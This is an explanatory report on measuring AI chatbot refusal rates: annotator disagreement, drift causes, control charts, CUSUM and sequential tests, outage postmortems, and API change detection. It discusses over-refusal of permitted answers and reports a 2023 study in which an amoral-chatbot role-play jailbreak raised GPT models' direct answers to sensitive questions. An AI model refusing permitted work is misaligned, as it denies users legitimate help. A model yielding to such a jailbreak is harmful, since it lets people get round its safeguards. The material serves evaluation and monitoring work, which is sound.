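People disagree fairly often about whether a response is a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, pairs of annotators gave the same label to between 89.7% and 95.3% of responses to XSTest's prompts. In the 50-response check by Howard and colleagues, the three annotators disagreed on 11 responses. The automatic panel differed from the human majority on five responses, all of them among those 11.

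Reviewers can disagree much more when they judge whether a response is appropriate. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Safety experts at Google also labelled each conversation. The expert label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did.

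If a company replaced these experts with the raters' majority, the share of conversations judged unsafe would fall by 26 percentage points with the same chatbot. The choice of reviewers probably affects judgements of refusals too, since someone who sees little danger in answering a question is more likely to think a refusal was a mistake. But DICES covers judgements of whether conversations are safe, so it doesn't show how often people disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

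One response to such disagreement is to treat it as error and try to remove it. Some of it clearly is error. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that would reproduce each DICES rater's labels. They found that some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions and better training could prevent this.

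Unclear policies caused other disagreements. Some raters considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without openly refusing or correcting the user, while the experts considered this safe. The policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough. The company has to settle this in its policy before it can call either group wrong.

The other response is to treat disagreement as evidence that people have different values. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to preserve these differences, with raters from several ethnic and age groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues report that millennial raters saw this as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it, a difference that a majority vote would hide.

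*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that replacing human annotators with language models can also remove useful disagreement, because the models tend to agree with one another more than people do. But they still disagree quite often. Oesterling and colleagues compared five language models, and every pair gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of a set of responses about drugs and weapons.

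It is hard to tell how much disagreement reflects values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences from careless ratings or poor task design. The rules that Oesterling and colleagues found are only approximate, reproducing 71 to 83% of the labels in tests on language models, so a rule can suggest but not prove why a rater objected.

People's values matter when a company writes its policy and decides whether its chatbot may answer a question about, say, mixing medicines with alcohol. Once the policy clearly permits the answer, a reviewer who marks it wrong because of a personal objection has made a mistake. The two stages are not fully separate, because a company often has to choose between competing values when it clarifies a vague rule.

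If reviewers still disagree because their values differ, a majority vote of three people is unstable. Suppose 60% of all potential reviewers would call a response safe and 40% unsafe, and none of them ever changes their mind. A random group of three will call it safe 65% of the time, and two such groups will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. The company learns more by recording the 60–40 split than either verdict.

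## Detecting a change in refusal behaviour over time

A company that replaces its reviewers can measure a different rate of wrong refusals even if the chatbot hasn't changed. When the measured rate changes, the company therefore has to find out why before deciding what to do.

### Four causes of a moving refusal rate

Suppose the refusal rate of a medicines chatbot rises from 1% to 2% in a month. The developers may have released a new model version or changed the system prompt or a safety classifier. Users may be asking different questions. The grader may also have changed, so that it now counts as refusals some responses it previously did not.

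A change in the mix of questions can double a bot's overall refusal rate even if the bot's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the bot refuses 30% of questions about sedatives and 0.4% of all others. If questions about sedatives make up 2% of the total, the overall rate is about 1%. If a news story raises their share to 5.4%, the overall rate rises to about 2%.

All four causes can affect a random sample of traffic, so the sample alone can't show which one is responsible. Fixed test prompts help because they stay the same when users change. The company can send them through the full product and also straight to the model, with a frozen system prompt and no classifiers. It can also run the current grader on an archive of old responses.

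| What changed | Random traffic | Fixed prompts, full product | Fixed prompts, model alone | Old responses, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Moves | Moves | Moves | Stays |
| System prompt or classifier | Moves | Moves | Stays | Stays |
| Users or requests | Moves | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Grader | Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves |

The table assumes that only one thing changed and that the fixed prompts cover the affected topic. If a new classifier blocks questions about sedatives and the test set has none, the refusal rate rises in the traffic but not on the fixed prompts, which looks like a change in users. Comparing refusal rates within each topic would reveal the mistake, because the rate for sedatives would have risen above 30%.

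The archive has to contain the responses themselves, because labels from the old grader can't be compared with labels from a new one. The imaginary grader that catches 95% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of other responses would flag 2.9% of all responses at a true refusal rate of 1%. If an update halved its false alarms, it would flag 1.9%, and anyone who compared that with last month's figure would wrongly conclude that refusals had fallen by a third. Relabelling last month's responses with the new grader would give 1.9% for both months.

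A grader that runs on another company's model can change without notice, so it makes sense to have it regularly relabel a few hundred old responses. Finding out whether the grader makes more mistakes on a new model's responses still requires fresh human labels.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The claim that ChatGPT's behaviour shifts within months goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent each version 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. They also repeated the questions with a popular jailbreak prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot.

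| Share of sensitive questions answered directly | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's fall from 21 answers to 5 is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 is less certain. If its ten answers had been divided between the two months at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. These are changes in wrongful compliance, since the models should have refused every question.

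GPT-4 also answered far fewer of 1,506 opinion poll questions, dropping from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed between the versions. Any claim about drift needs a baseline for run-to-run variation, so Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. They found that 2.8% of answers changed between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs.

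Other results from the first version of the paper got more attention. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 had correctly labelled 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. It reported a further test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". The model's usual guess had changed, but it had never been good at the task. The critique also objected that the paper had counted working code as a failure if the model added anything around it.

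The revised paper addresses both points. With composite numbers included, GPT-4's accuracy still falls sharply, from 84% to 51%, though this may partly reflect easier numbers, since Chen and colleagues, unlike the critics, did not exclude composites with small factors. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests fell from 52% to 10% when the code was tested as written, but rose from 52% to 70% when the researchers first removed the added text.

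This criticism does not undermine the sensitive-question result, because refusal is a behaviour and people read every response. But the style of GPT-4's refusals also changed. In March it wrote a paragraph explaining why it refused, and in June it often just apologised and declined. A phrase matcher would probably catch the short apology more reliably than the paragraph, so it could count more refusals in June even if refusals had not increased.

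OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate, dated versions, so the study doesn't show that a model changed silently. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more closely, repeating questions from 21 benchmarks every day or month. According to Chen and colleagues, most shifts *ChatLog* found on common benchmarks were below 5%.

### Looking every day

A company that watches its own chatbot will want to check more often than twice a year, but every check is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the company runs an independent test at the 5% level each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

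$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

Pooling the data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company adds each day's conversations to a running total, tests the total, and stops at the first significant result. Because the daily results overlap, false alarms accumulate more slowly, but the chance of at least one is still about 19% after ten tests. If the company keeps testing indefinitely, it will eventually get a significant result even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

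### Control charts

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to decide which daily variations deserve attention. The inspector plots each day's rate and investigates only if it crosses a limit, usually set three standard errors from the normal rate. For a normal refusal rate *p* and a daily sample of *n* conversations, the upper limit is

$$p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 1,000, the limit is 1.94%, so the company investigates on any day with 20 or more refusals. If the true rate stays at 1%, this will happen about once in 300 days. If the true rate rises to 2%, it will happen on slightly more than half of all days, and the company will notice the change after about two days on average.

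Detecting a change takes much longer with small samples. With 100 conversations a day, the formula gives a limit just under four refusals, but four or more will occur by chance about once in 54 days, because the three-standard-error rule is inaccurate for such small counts. Raising the limit to five reduces false alarms to about one in 290 days. But at a true rate of 2%, only one day in 20 has five or more refusals, so the company will wait 20 days on average to detect the doubling.

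### Cumulative sums

A control chart ignores everything before today, so it forgets a week of slightly high counts. A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up. Each day the company takes yesterday's sum, adds today's number of refusals *x*, and subtracts an allowance *k*. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

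With 100 conversations a day, the company expects one refusal a day at the normal rate and two at the rate it wants to detect, so it can set *k* halfway between them, at 1.5. The sum then loses half a point a day on average while the rate is normal, which keeps it near zero, and gains half a point a day on average after the rate doubles. The company investigates when the sum reaches 5. This limit gives about one false alarm in 290 days, the same as the control chart.

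In the series below, the true rate rises from 1% to 2% at the start of day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The rule triggers an alarm on day 11, the seventh day at the higher rate. The control chart would not have triggered one by then, because no single day had five refusals. The sum was last at zero on day 4, which suggests that the change happened around then.

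The advantage over the chart depends on the daily sample. With false alarms about equally rare, these are the approximate average delays when the refusal rate rises from 1% to 2%:

| Conversations a day | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 days | 9 to 10 days |
| 300 | 7 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 2 days |

The company needs a second sum to detect a fall in refusals. This sum grows when there are too few refusals. On harmful test prompts, a fall would mean that the model had begun to answer requests it should refuse.

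Both methods also need a good estimate of the normal rate. If the company estimates it from a single week of 100 conversations a day and finds seven refusals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2%, and 2% is the rate the company wants to detect.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

A sequential test lets a company check results constantly after launching a new model while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. To test whether the refusal rate is higher than 1%, the company starts with a score of 1, doubles it for each refusal, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 for each response that isn't a refusal. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a refusal rate of 2% divided by its probability at 1%.

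If the true rate is 1%, the score falls slightly after most responses and doubles after a few. On average these changes cancel out, because the expected multiplier is exactly 1:

$$0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.98}{0.99} = 1$$

The score is like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. So the company can check the score after every conversation and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%. If the true rate is 2%, the score takes about 800 conversations on average to reach 20.

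The sequential test works best when the company knows when to start it. During 1,000 conversations at the normal rate, the score typically falls to about 0.04. If the rate doubles after that, the score first has to rise back to where it started, and detection takes about twice as long. The cumulative sum avoids this because it never drops below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. A company could reasonably use a sequential test after each launch and a cumulative sum the rest of the time.

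### Three faults at Anthropic

A statistical rule can't detect a problem that the checks don't measure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long conversations. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A configuration error on 25 August caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code for choosing tokens exposed a third fault, a bug that sometimes excluded the most likely token.

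Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not change the final score. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory.

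Anthropic's account concerns the quality of answers in general, but a change in refusals could go unnoticed in the same way if only a few servers were faulty. Suppose the faulty servers refused 10% of requests and the others 1%. With 0.8% of traffic on the faulty servers, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 1.07%, and a single before-and-after comparison would need about 310,000 conversations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 16% of traffic on them, the overall rate would be 2.4%, and about 1,300 conversations in each period would be enough. If the company recorded which server produced each reply, it could compare the two groups directly with about 100 conversations from each.

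The average also doesn't show how unevenly a fault affects users. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others.

Anthropic responded by designing tests that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. A test that ran fixed prompts only on a test server would have missed the routing fault.

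### Detecting a changed model from outside

Developers who use a model through an API can check cheaply whether it has changed, without access to the provider's servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the method compares averages over time. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

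The researchers followed 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. Their alarm resembles a control chart with a very strict limit, 12 standard deviations above the recent average. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect them to stay the same. None were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two others didn't reply.

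Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the returned text, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return token probabilities. They look for very short prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that repeated requests at temperature 0 sometimes return one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the model always returns the same token.

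Suppose a prompt returns each of two tokens half the time. Three requests will all return the same token 25% of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence. With five such prompts, the chance that every prompt returns the same token three times is about one in 1,000. The researchers used five prompts and three requests a day to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days, and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

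*You've Changed* (2025) compares longer pieces of text collected at different times, using a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. This method can also detect some prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the model's input.

These methods are good at detecting that something changed, but they don't identify what. One of the 37 alarms probably came from a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. A new graphics processor can also cause an alarm without affecting refusals. The methods can also miss a change in refusals. A provider could add a classifier that blocks every biology question, and the reply to "x" would stay the same. An outside tester can use these cheap checks to decide when to run a set of refusal prompts, but should also run the prompts occasionally when there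 is no alarm.

### One week before and one week after

Comparing the week before a launch with the week after it can be misleading even with a huge sample, because rates also vary from week to week with the same model. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The categories with the largest variation differed more between models. OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments, so some of the variation within them may come from those changes and not from users. The study didn't track refusals, but there is little reason to expect them to be steadier.

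Suppose a chatbot refuses 0.8% of 100,000 conversations in the week before a launch and 1.2% of 100,000 in the week after. The sampling error of the difference is only about 0.04 percentage points, so the rise is highly significant by an ordinary test. But if the weekly rate normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, two weeks with the same model will differ by 0.4 points or more about one time in six. Sampling ten million conversations from the same two weeks would reduce the sampling error but not this weekly variation.

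Comparing more weeks helps. With eight weeks on each side of the launch, chance would very rarely produce a gap of 0.4 points between the averages if the weeks vary independently. They may not, because the school year or a slow change in the user base can move the rate in one direction for months. If the company changed the system prompt on the day of the launch, adding more weeks will not separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

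A company can avoid most of these problems by running both versions at the same time and assigning users to them at random. Both groups then send the same mix of requests in the same week, and the same grader can label the responses without knowing which version wrote them. If both versions have the same system prompt and classifiers, a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the model or from how the grader reacts to the model's writing style.
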